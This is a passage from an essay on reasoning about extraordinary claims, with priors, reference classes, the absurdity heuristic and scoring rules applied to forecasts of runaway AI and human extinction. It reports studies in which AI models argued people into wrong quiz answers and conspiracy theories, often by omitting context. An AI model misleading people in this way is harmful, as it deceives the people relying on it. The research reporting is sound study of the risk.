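Deming thinks this kind of abuse is common in science. In 2007 some geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. They cited iridium-rich sediment layers, glass spherules, and signs of widespread fires. Critics called this an extraordinary claim needing extraordinary evidence, and worried that "spectacular stories" would use up science's credibility. Deming objects that the geologists had significant evidence, and that considering alternative theories is essential to science.

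Deming therefore proposes that a claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence supports its exact opposite, a definition he attributes to Hume. The claim that a released stone will hang in the air is extraordinary, because people have watched countless stones fall. The claim that somebody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine was never extraordinary, because stones don't have engines or wings, so their falling was not evidence against it. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, McMahon similarly accepts the rule for claims known to be highly improbable or contrary to well-supported science, but thinks it irrational to apply it more widely.

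This is a useful corrective, but Deming takes it too far. He says that a thousand failed attempts at cold fusion (producing nuclear energy at around room temperature) would count against a new attempt only if the apparatus and circumstances were identical in all respects, but no two experiments are. If somebody repainted the laboratory and tried again, the thousand failures would still be excellent evidence that it wouldn't work. We have to judge which differences matter, as wings do to flight.

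Deming also says that extraordinary evidence just means a very large number of observations, so a million falls of a piece of lead could be outweighed only by a million and one cases of it staying up. By that standard, the lottery result would be unbelievable again. A single report can outweigh prior odds of a million to one against a claim if such a report would hardly ever appear when the claim was false.

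The strict definition isn't really Hume's either. Hume describes an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. He acknowledges that the prince had no evidence against ice, having never been anywhere cold enough for it to form. Hume still thinks the prince "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony, because ice was so unlike anything he knew. The prince was wrong, but a reasonable prior can favour the wrong answer. His prior did not justify refusing to consider further reports.

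### Whether runaway AI is an extraordinary claim

Laplace could calculate how improbable a draw from an urn was because he knew what the urn contained. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about a new technology, so people who agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence can still disagree about whether a particular claim is extraordinary.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) applies the rule to the idea that worried Coxon and Hubinger, that AI systems will improve themselves until they far surpass us. He uses "extraordinary" to mean having a low prior probability. The version he attacks requires intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite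 at 18 months. Thorstad says that supporters of the idea must give "many excellent reasons" to expect such growth, and that we should think it unlikely until they do. He says it is not enough to show that the growth is physically possible or that nothing we know rules it out.

Thorstad gives several reasons for the low prior. Fast growth tends to slow down. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Good ideas also get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteen-fold, so companies had to put in far more money and labour. Growth can also hit physical limits,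 such as the supply of energy. Finally, one slow step can hold up a whole process. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, the process can become at most ten times faster, however quick the rest is.

He also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance, such as in the ratings of chess programs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and whether AI has improved quickly or slowly here depends on the choice of scale.

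Thorstad then looks at the evidence on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, as when Alan Turing helped invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy discoveries. Bostrom had assumed that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent, partly because computer chips had improved steadily under what he took to be roughly constant effort, but the effort was not constant.

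These are good replies, and they show that the published arguments for an explosion were thin. The appeal to the burden of proof adds less. Thorstad counts it as one of five reasons for scepticism, but it hardly seems like a separate reason, because the other four are most of why the prior is low. He also doesn't say how low the prior is or how strong the evidence would have to be, so it is difficult to tell when anyone has met the burden. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry complain that both sides in disputes about pseudoscience often just assign the burden of proof to each other, and they recommend stating it in terms of probabilities and decisions instead.

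An obvious reply to Thorstad is that an AI might be dangerous without being nearly as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. That weaker claim must be at least as probable as the stronger one. Thorstad answers that people who give up the claim of an intelligence explosion have to work harder to explain how a less powerful AI could kill everyone. He notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not do so.

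### Trying to justify "that's too wild"

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that there was a more than 10% chance that AI would bring about a qualitatively different future by 2036, and about a 50% chance by 2060. He says his own first reaction to such forecasts was that they were too wild, and he tries to work out what could justify that reaction.

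He suggests that when we cannot find the flaw in a claim but it still seems too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. If a founder says that her startup will be the next Google, we think of all the other startups whose founders said the same. That gives us a prior, and we can then ask what is different about hers.

One way to get a prior for AI is to count centuries. Karnofsky claims a 15% to 30% chance that ours is the most important century in history. But if humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. To reach his estimate from a prior of 1 in 1,000, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to 430, or about 18,000 to 43,000 if the prior is 1 in 100,000. He defends a prior of about 1 in 1,000, because he thinks it reasonable to expect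 humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries. He admits that this still leaves him with something to prove, and gives further reasons to think our century unusual. One is that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history.

Another way to estimate the chance of human-level AI is to look at how long people have been trying to build it. Under Laplace's rule, if something has happened *n* times in a row and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). By 2021, researchers had failed to build human-level AI for about 65 years, so the rule gives a 66 in 67 chance of failing for another year and about a 1.5% chance of success. A report from Karnofsky's foundation refined this method to allow for the growing number of researchers and amount of computing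 power. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

These priors are lower than Karnofsky's own figures, but not low enough to require extraordinary evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 would raise 13% to 50%. But the method is meant for people who know very little. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, then remarked that someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident. Thorstad's bottlenecks and everything AI has done since 2021 are knowledge of this kind.

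Karnofsky also objects that some reasons for disbelief are too general. Presumably somebody will live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. But a rule can mislead a few people and still be a good one. Everybody with a lottery ticket, including the winner, should assume that it has lost until they see the result. His objection does hold against people who would keep assuming this after seeing the result, or who demand a kind of evidence that nobody could have in time.

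Karnofsky argues in a companion essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, that the alternatives to his view are wild too. He thinks that our descendants, or our machines, may start to spread through the galaxy soon after an explosion of productivity this century. If this took 100,000 years instead, as a more conservative person might expect, the difference would be less than one pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history, and we would still be living at the very start of the change. He gives more than a 50% chance to the sceptical view that the expansion will never happen, but thinks that being nearly certain of this would take wild confidence about the limits of technology, human extinction or aliens.

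This is like Schwitzgebel's point about theories of the mind. If every answer is wild, wildness is no reason to reject one. But the essay does not make an early date more probable. Although the gap between this century and 100,000 years from now is too small to see on a chart of the galaxy's history, it determines whether anybody alive today should expect to see the change. The essay doesn't answer Thorstad either, because his doubts are about how fast AI can improve, not about our place in cosmic history.

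### Choosing the reference class

Karnofsky's priors differ so much because each comes from a different reference class, the set of past cases that we compare a claim with. Most claims belong to many reference classes. One example is the claim that AI will end the world as we know it within a century, for better or worse. A sceptic might compare it with past prophecies that the world was about to end, which have a dismal record, while a believer might compare it with agriculture and industry, which did transform human life.

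Suppose the sceptic has a list of 200 such prophecies, all of them false. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one is true is 1 in 202. The believer has two transformations to count, but must decide how far back to start counting. The last column of the table shows how likely each of them finds the claim after seeing the same evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of 100.

| Reference class | Prior | After the evidence |
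|---|---|---|
| 200 failed prophecies | 1 in 202 | 33% |
| Two transformations in the 300,000 years of modern humans | 1 in 1,500 per century | 6% |
| Two transformations in the last 10,000 years | 1 in 50 per century | 67% |

These people agree about the evidence, yet one thinks the claim is probably true and another thinks it very unlikely. The believer's reference class can even give a lower prior than the sceptic's. None of these figures is a prior for human extinction. Agriculture and industry didn't kill everyone, so anyone who starts from them still has to estimate how likely the next transformation is to do so. The list of prophecies doesn't help with that estimate either, because nobody would be alive to add a correct prophecy of extinction to it.

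Each class also leaves out something important. Many prophets of doom relied on scripture or astrology, so a forecast based on measurements of computers shares their conclusion but not their method. The list of transformations includes only successes, and a fairer list would also include the technologies that well-informed people expected to transform the world but that didn't.

In January 2026 a commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* proposed that superintelligence is especially likely to arrive in decades that have already seen astonishing progress in AI and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon. Another commenter, fergusq, questioned whether the past decade's progress was as rapid as it feels. The proposal is sensible, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. If recent progress is the reason for giving this decade a higher prior probability, it can't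 be used again to raise the odds further.

Someone who cannot decide between reference classes can average their priors, weighting each class by how apt it seems. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 10% chance that the last 10,000 years are the right comparison, and that every other class gives a prior of zero. The average is still 1 in 500. To get it down to one in a million, the sceptic would have to give the 10,000-year class a weight of no more than 1 in 20,000, and few people can be that sure which reference class is right.

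## The view that one may decline an argument without finding its flaw

To apply Bayes' rule to an argument, a listener needs some idea of how strong the argument is, and in some subjects he may have none. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls discovering this when he was young and read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of the history of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals then won him back, and this went on for several more rounds.

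Reading other cranks got Alexander out of this. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, and huge waves from a meteor strike all at once. He had found all these theories practically proven, but at least some had to be wrong, so he could not rely on his sense of being convinced in ancient history. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and to stop listening to good arguments against them. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness". "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and "learned helplessness" is the psychologists' term for giving up when nothing one does seems to help.

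Alexander was answering a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing a valid argument when they hear one. Alexander thinks most people are better off without this skill, because he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and so could any politician or swindler. People who are easily out-argued protect themselves by never letting anyone talk them into a belief that sounds weird. Alexander trusts his own reasoning except in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

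### What being convinced is worth

Alexander calls his policy the correct Bayesian one. The evidence is that an argument convinced him. Its likelihood ratio is how often arguments for true claims convince him, divided by how often arguments for false claims do. If both convince him 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, and a claim with a prior probability of 1% stays at 1%. If arguments for false claims instead convince him 30% of the time, the ratio is 3, and the claim's probability rises to only about 3%. For it to reach 50%, arguments for false claims would have to convince him less than 1% of the time.

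The reader with a ratio of 3 learns more from an argument that does not convince him. He is unconvinced by arguments for 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones, so the probability he gives the claim should fall from 1% to about 0.14%.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone and got 70% right. Others chatted with a partner who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. With a human partner, they got 78% right when the partner argued for the right answer and 62% when the partner argued for the wrong one, an average of 70%. With the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 82% and 55%. On balance, people would have done just as well to ignore the chat. Over ten questions,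 though, they became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, but showed no clear change when it argued for a right one.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation even closer to Alexander's case. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. A very large change of mind was better evidence of which side was right, since 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory,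 compared with 7% when it argued for one.

Alexander's calculation also depends on who is arguing, as Gwern pointed out in a comment on the 2013 version of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. If half of someone's beliefs are false but 90% of the arguments he hears are for true claims, he should believe everything he hears, even if he can't tell a good argument from a bad one. A student with a chemistry textbook is roughly in this position, unlike a reader of books about Atlantis. So before declining to listen, a person needs some idea of how common bad arguments are in the field, as well as how badly he judges arguments.

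Another commenter, celandine13, thought that educated people could learn to judge strange claims for themselves. When she was confused about AI, she read papers and textbooks and talked to researchers. She could also catch arithmetic errors in a popular author's books without being a fitness expert. Alexander told someone who made a similar suggestion that the evidence usually leaves room for dispute, for instance about which of several conflicting studies was done well. Both may be right about different subjects, since anyone can check a sum but learning to date a Bronze Age pot takes years.

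### The visitors in robes

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski applied Alexander's essay to AI in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He describes himself as incredibly persuadable. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a late-night radio show about fringe theories, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He says stories about superintelligence give him the same feeling.

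He asks the audience to imagine that some people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. Someone who takes the inside view asks how they know and judges their answers. Someone who takes the outside view ignores content and goes by form and context. Even if the answers seem irrefutable after an hour, this person still counts it against the visitors that they wear robes and beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, because in all the listener's experience such people are a cult. The visitors may have a brilliant argument for disregarding all this, but the listener has reason to distrust that argument too.

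Cegłowski adds that many believers in superintelligence are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue anyone. If he is right, a listener should give less weight to being convinced by them. Suppose a clumsy speaker convinces a listener of 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while a brilliant speaker convinces him of 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Being convinced by the clumsy speaker then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the claim, compared with about 1.1 for the brilliant speaker.

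He also has technical objections, but he thinks that even people who find the arguments persuasive should hesitate because of what surrounds them. Among the things he finds suspicious are:

- Believers multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future people, which makes poverty or malaria seem trivial by comparison.
- The belief resembles a religion. It has an all-powerful being, an urgent need to act, appeals for money, and by his count four separate ways to become immortal.
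- Other strange beliefs come with it, such as that we will upload our minds, colonise the galaxy, or turn out to be living in a computer simulation.
- Nobody can test the ideas by experiment, and enthusiasts admire each other for holding outlandish ones.
- Believers see themselves as a few heroes saving the world, seek power so as to get there before the machines, and start to behave like the scheming AIs they imagine.

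These features are evidence against the belief only if they are more common among false beliefs than true ones. A hunger for power is a good reason to watch the believers, but people who were right about superintelligence could be just as power-hungry. The promise of immortality is better evidence, because people believe comforting things without much reason. But it counts more against the hope that AI will save us than against the fear that it will kill us, which is not comforting. The strongest evidence is the lack of experiments combined with admiration for outlandish ideas, because a group with both would produce many convincing mistakes and have trouble finding them.

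Cegłowski lays out the argument for superintelligence premise by premise, then tells a story about a robot that makes itself funnier and funnier until all of humanity dies laughing. He says he tells it to "vaccinate" the audience against the argument. Alexander had already worried about this kind of vaccination in Slate Star Codex's *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014). Psychologists find that people who meet several weak arguments for a position become resistant to stronger ones. Alexander's example is a Christian who hears that Jesus was copied from the god Mithras, looks it up, finds that it is untrue, and pays less attention to the next atheist, whose argument may be much better. People can laugh at the robot story without finding anything wrong with the premises.

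### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

Matthew Gray replied to Cegłowski on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017). He agrees that weirdness is real evidence against an idea. But suppose two people both look a bit like cranks, and one predicts without a good argument that UFOs will land in Greenland within a century, while the other gives good arguments that somebody will build human-level AI in that time. Once Gray has heard them both, he sees little reason to care how they looked, because the arguments *screen off* their appearance.

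One piece of evidence screens off another if it makes the other irrelevant. If a colleague comes in with a wet umbrella, it is probably raining. But someone who has just looked out of the window learns nothing more from the umbrella. In symbols:

P(rain | window, umbrella) = P(rain | window)

A geologist's opinion about a rock is good evidence because geologists have usually looked at the facts and reasoned well about them. Someone who has the same facts and can follow the reasoning no longer needs the opinion.

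Gray argues that a useful objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. If a clown says that 2 + 2 = 5, one can object that he is a clown, but this objection works just as well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4. The objection that the claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the first clown.

This is right for people who can do the sum, but screening off depends on the listener. Suppose that claims by people who look like cranks are true 1% of the time, and claims by professors 50%. The table shows how likely a claim is to be true once its argument has convinced a listener, for three different listeners.

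| Listener | Likelihood ratio of being convinced | Claim by an apparent crank | Claim by a professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot judge the argument | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Judges it poorly | 3 | 3% | 75% |
| Can check every step | 10,000 | 99% | 99.99% |

The speaker's appearance hardly matters to a listener who can check every step of the argument, but a listener who cannot judge the argument has nothing else to go on. He would be foolish to ignore the speaker's appearance because somebody told him that appearances add no evidence once the argument has been given.

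In 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter full of strange formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras. It looked like a letter from a crank. Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood spent an evening working through the formulas and decided that Ramanujan was a genius. People without their training could have studied the same pages all evening and learned almost nothing about whether the formulas were true.

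A speaker's honesty matters even when a listener can check every statement, because the listener may not know what the speaker has left out. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell to about 6%, but the AI still raised people's belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, partly by presenting facts without the context that would explain them.

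Gray's reply therefore works for a computer scientist who has spent a month studying the arguments about superintelligence, at least on the parts that a computer scientist can judge. It is much weaker for the audience Cegłowski had in mind, people who feel persuaded after an hour's conversation.

### Who should decline

Gray also complains that outside-view arguments are too easy to use against unusual views that are correct. The agronomist Norman Borlaug bred high-yielding wheat, and many people credit him with saving up to a billion lives. If he had predicted this, anyone could have replied that almost nobody in history has saved a billion people. Gray thinks missing every such "first" is acceptable when experiments are cheap, since they will correct the mistake, but he calls it a fatal flaw when experiments are expensive or dangerous.

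Some people can leave new claims to specialists. Alexander can safely ignore new theories of the Bronze Age, because little depends on his opinion and the archaeologists will tell him if they change their minds. He defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies on similar grounds. By one estimate he repeats, 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong, so a doctor does well to wait until specialists have replicated the studies and pooled the results.

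A layperson who declines an argument without finding its flaw is relying on somebody else, and has to choose the right people. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* notes that few people can evaluate the evidence about conspiracy theories, and that those who reject them nearly always do so because they trust some source of information. People can trust the wrong source, and Alexander remarks that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Journalists and campaigners can also misreport what the experts think. In a later essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites a newspaper article that said only 36% of economists supported school vouchers, which implied that most were opposed. In fact only 19% were opposed, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

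Experts have less excuse for declining, because other people rely on them to look, but they still can't look at everything. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gets emails every day from people who wrongly think they have solved famous problems, and says he has to dismiss most of them because the sender seems like an idiot. This does little harm if some expert somewhere reads the more promising ones, but a lot if all experts dismiss everything and nobody knows it.

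Alexander describes how this could happen in a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. A security guard who hears noises at night learns that it is always the wind, and stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" painted on it would do the job as well. Similarly, someone who is 99.9% sure that a disaster won't happen might raise his confidence to 99.999% after several experts agree with him. That increase would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. But if the experts would have said the same whatever the facts were, their reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the crank histories that convinced Alexander.

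A government has the same problem with its advisers. In Alexander's fable, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her vulcanologists study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others always say that the volcano is not erupting, and the queen promotes them for being right. An adviser who always says this has a 97% chance of making no mistakes in a thirty-year career, and an institute of such advisers has a 61% chance of making none in five centuries. Since advisers can earn a good record by always saying no, the queen should also ask what they examined and what evidence would have changed their answer.

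A minister who can't follow an argument about AI may reasonably decline to judge it, but should then ask someone else to judge it. The senior Democrat who thought it a waste for staff to study AI in depth, but supported a committee to do so, did roughly this.

Alexander accepts that if everyone declined arguments without finding their flaws, nobody would ever discover that something basic was wrong. He says that people who never learn to do this are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover such mistakes and get others to consider them.

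Dismissing a bad argument without explaining its flaw can also harm people who have already heard it. As a teenager, Alexander believed in Atlantis and went scuba diving to see what looked like underwater pyramids. The sceptics he consulted told him that there was no evidence and that believers were stupid or racist. None of them explained the pyramids, which were natural rock formations. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* that they could have saved him five years. The conspiracy experiments suggest that an explanation would have been worth trying. After the AI had talked people into a theory, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims. Belief dropped by 19 points, to below where it had started.

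### Keeping the prior

Alexander says that if someone insists on telling him about the Bronze Age, he will nod and then refuse to "admit even the slightest possibility" that they are right. His calculation doesn't support this refusal. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a 1% claim at 1% and a 30% claim at 30%, so hearing it gives him no reason to become surer that its conclusion is false.

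He would need another reason to deny the conclusion outright. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl tries to supply one in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). Fantl argues that a person can know that an argument is misleading even after spending a long time on it, finding every step compelling, and failing to find the flaw. An amateur should expect to miss the flaw in a sophisticated argument, so missing it gives him little reason to change his mind. But like the Moorean reply, this defense is available only to people who already knew that the conclusion was false.

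Alexander's later advice to young internet users is more consistent with the arithmetic. When a strange theory seems convincing, he recommends telling themselves that the evidence looks overwhelming on the inside view, but that the theory sounds like a classic conspiracy theory on the outside view. They needn't settle the matter at once. His own doubts about Atlantis remained a "knot" in his beliefs for years, and he eventually resolved them without having embarrassed himself much.

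Someone who follows this policy about AI should be as unmoved by a clever argument that superintelligence is impossible as by one that it will kill us. He should take his prior from people who can judge, as Alexander did with the archaeologists. The archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but people who know about AI don't agree about the danger. If he gives nine times as much weight to experts who put the chance of extinction at zero as he does to Hinton, who puts it at 10% to 20%, his own estimate should be 1% to 2%.

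## The view that seeming absurd is a poor guide to the future

A layperson may distrust a theory of the Bronze Age because it sounds weird. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in a 2007 essay that this test works well for most everyday claims but very badly for claims about the future.

Under the absurdity heuristic, the less an event resembles what usually happens, the less likely we think it is. Examples of such events are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life, and machines thinking. It still seems safe to rule out the first three, but not thinking machines.

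Yudkowsky also suspects that an absurd claim bothers us more when somebody wants us to rely on it. We object less to a man who says he saw a little blue man in the street than to one who says a little blue man will bring us a pot of gold if we hand over our wallets. Yudkowsky has noticed that people object unusually strongly to forecasts of new technology, and thinks this might be part of the reason.

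### When the heuristic becomes a bias

The essay's central passage, which Alexander reprints in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, describes three circumstances in which the heuristic leads people astray.

Seeming absurd is a poor guide when we know the underlying laws. Nearly everything falls when released, so an object that falls upward sounds absurd. But a litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of helium about 0.2, so each litre of helium can lift about a gram. A party balloon holds roughly 14 litres and its rubber weighs about 3 grams, so it rises. Yudkowsky says that a calculation like this should completely override the surface impression, though people may find it hard to trust until they see the balloon go up. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a charge of fraud for selling shares on the "absurd and deliberately misleading" promise of sending the human voice across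 the Atlantic, which engineers did in 1915.

The heuristic can also mislead people when abstract evidence, such as statistics, should outweigh it. Yudkowsky took studies to show that spending more on medicine than people already do has no net effect on their health. Someone who rejects this because medicine obviously cures people is trusting a surface rule over the data. Relying on the heuristic is more defensible here than in the balloon example, because many medical studies are wrong.

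Finally, the surface regularities may not last as long as the period being forecast. Yudkowsky says the future is usually absurd because its surface rules change over fifty years. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke said much the same in about 1964, in a passage that *Arthur C Clarke and the futurist's inflection point* (2018) reproduces. Clarke said that progress will make a prophet's reasonable-sounding predictions look ridiculously conservative within 20 or 50 years, and that everybody would laugh at a prophet who described the future exactly as it was going to be.

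Bayes' rule shows why it matters how far ahead we are forecasting. Absurdity counts against a claim only if false claims sound absurd more often than true ones do. Suppose half of all false claims about tomorrow sound absurd, but only one true claim in a thousand does. An absurd-sounding claim that we would otherwise have given a 10% chance then drops to about 0.02%. Now suppose that 95% of false forecasts and 80% of true forecasts for fifty years ahead sound absurd. An absurd-sounding forecast that starts at 10% then drops only to about 8.6%.

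None of this makes any particular absurd forecast likely. If a hundred absurd things each have an independent 1% chance of happening, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Someone can therefore expect something absurd to happen and still bet against each one.

Yudkowsky still thought that some things could be ruled out. He wrote that, as far as we know, none of the 20th-century events that would have seemed absurd in the 19th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which people knew by 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version of the law. When a uranium nucleus splits, the pieces have about a thousandth less mass than the original, and a great deal of energy appears. Physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy, as in Einstein's E = mc².

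### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

In the uranium example, a scientist reasons from a sound law but reaches the wrong conclusion because his list of energy sources is incomplete. Clarke imagines telling him in about 1890 that two lumps of a certain metal, brought together suddenly, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal. The scientist replies that energy cannot come from nowhere, and that there is no chemical reaction, battery, coiled spring, flywheel or other known source present to supply it.

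In "The Failure of Imagination", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke describes a forecaster who reasons correctly from the available facts but goes wrong because a vital fact is still undiscovered and he doesn't allow for that possibility. Clarke's real-life example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. Within half a century of Comte's death, astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colours with a spectroscope. Clarke doesn't blame Comte for failing to foresee the spectroscope, since he thinks nobody could have.

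Clarke is more critical of what he calls failures of nerve, in which people have all the relevant facts and still cannot see, or cannot accept, where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb declared that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine, at about the time the Wright brothers were building one. Newcomb had enough imagination to allow that somebody might discover how to neutralise gravity, but he didn't understand aerodynamics.

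Another example from Clarke's chapter "The Failure of Nerve" is Professor A. W. Bickerton, who in 1926 dismissed the "foolish idea" of shooting at the Moon. Bickerton's argument went like this:

1. To escape the Earth's gravity, a projectile must travel at 7 miles a second.
2. At that speed, each gram of it has 15,180 calories of energy.
3. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive, supplies less than 1,500 calories per gram.
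4. So the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even if it carries nothing.

The figures are right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket can burn it near the Earth and send only the payload on, so line 3 means only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine. Kerosene and liquid oxygen also hold more energy for their weight. In 1941, the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity.

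These men gave reasons for calling an idea absurd, and other people could find the mistakes in those reasons. Their cases are therefore weaker evidence against the absurdity heuristic than they first appear, unless a sense of absurdity stopped Bickerton and Campbell from checking their own assumptions, as Clarke thinks it did. He says that competent people make enormous errors when they start by assuming that what they are investigating is impossible. The two cases also complicate Yudkowsky's advice to let calculation override surface impressions, because a calculation with a bad premise can make a surface impression look like a result of physics.

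Clarke concluded that calling an idea fantastic is no argument against it, since most of what had happened in the previous fifty years was fantastic. He also claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. Nobody could refute that claim, because one can always explain a failure by saying that people didn't want it enough.

Clarke also made the opposite mistake. In a talk given around 1970 about life in 2001, he predicted that every home would have a screen that could show any newspaper in the world at the touch of a button. He also thought that by 2001 ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist and housewives might have servants bred from chimpanzees. He was right about the newspapers but not the chimpanzees, so someone who dismissed the whole talk as absurd would have been only partly right.

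### "Absurd" against "I don't know"

Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done worse than "maximum entropy", meaning spreading one's confidence evenly over the possibilities. He says people would have done better to say "I don't know".

To test this, we need a way to score forecasts. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

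penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who gave 100% to what happened gets a penalty of zero. The penalty is 0.69 for a forecaster who gave it 50%, 4.61 for one who gave it 1%, and infinite for one who gave it zero. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares this last forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The score is also strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that this means a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating the probabilities she really believes.

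Suppose four people consider the same hundred absurd-sounding claims, and each person gives every claim the same probability. The table shows each person's total penalty, so lower is better.

| Probability given to every claim | 1 claim comes true | 10 come true | 15 come true | 30 come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 14 | 138 | 207 | 414 |
| 1% | 6 | 47 | 70 | 139 |
| 10% | 13 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
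| 50% ("I don't know") | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Someone who says 1% every time pays 4.605 for each claim that comes true and 0.010 for each that doesn't. Someone who says 50% always pays 0.693. If *f* is the share of claims that come true, they do equally well when

4.605*f* + 0.010(1 − *f*) = 0.693

which gives *f* ≈ 0.149. So "absurd", taken to mean 1%, does worse than "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of absurd-sounding claims come true. If it means one in a million, 5% is enough. If it means flatly impossible, a single claim that comes true is enough.

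Yudkowsky says that people ruled out what actually happened as "far too absurd to be considered", which sounds like giving it a probability of zero. If they did, he is right that absurdity was a poor guide, but by the same test, so is any weather forecaster who has ever wrongly said there was no chance of rain. If they only thought it unlikely, we would need to know how many absurd-sounding claims came true, and Yudkowsky doesn't count them. His evidence is what happened in the 20th century, so it leaves out absurd-sounding predictions that failed, such as chimpanzee servants.

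The table also shows that when one claim in ten comes true, a forecast of 10% does much better than a forecast of either 1% or 50%. A forecast of 10% does better than 1% whenever more than about 4% of the claims come true, and better than 50% whenever fewer than about 27% do. Someone who thinks that absurd-sounding claims are usually false, but not nearly always, should therefore give them a probability like 10%.

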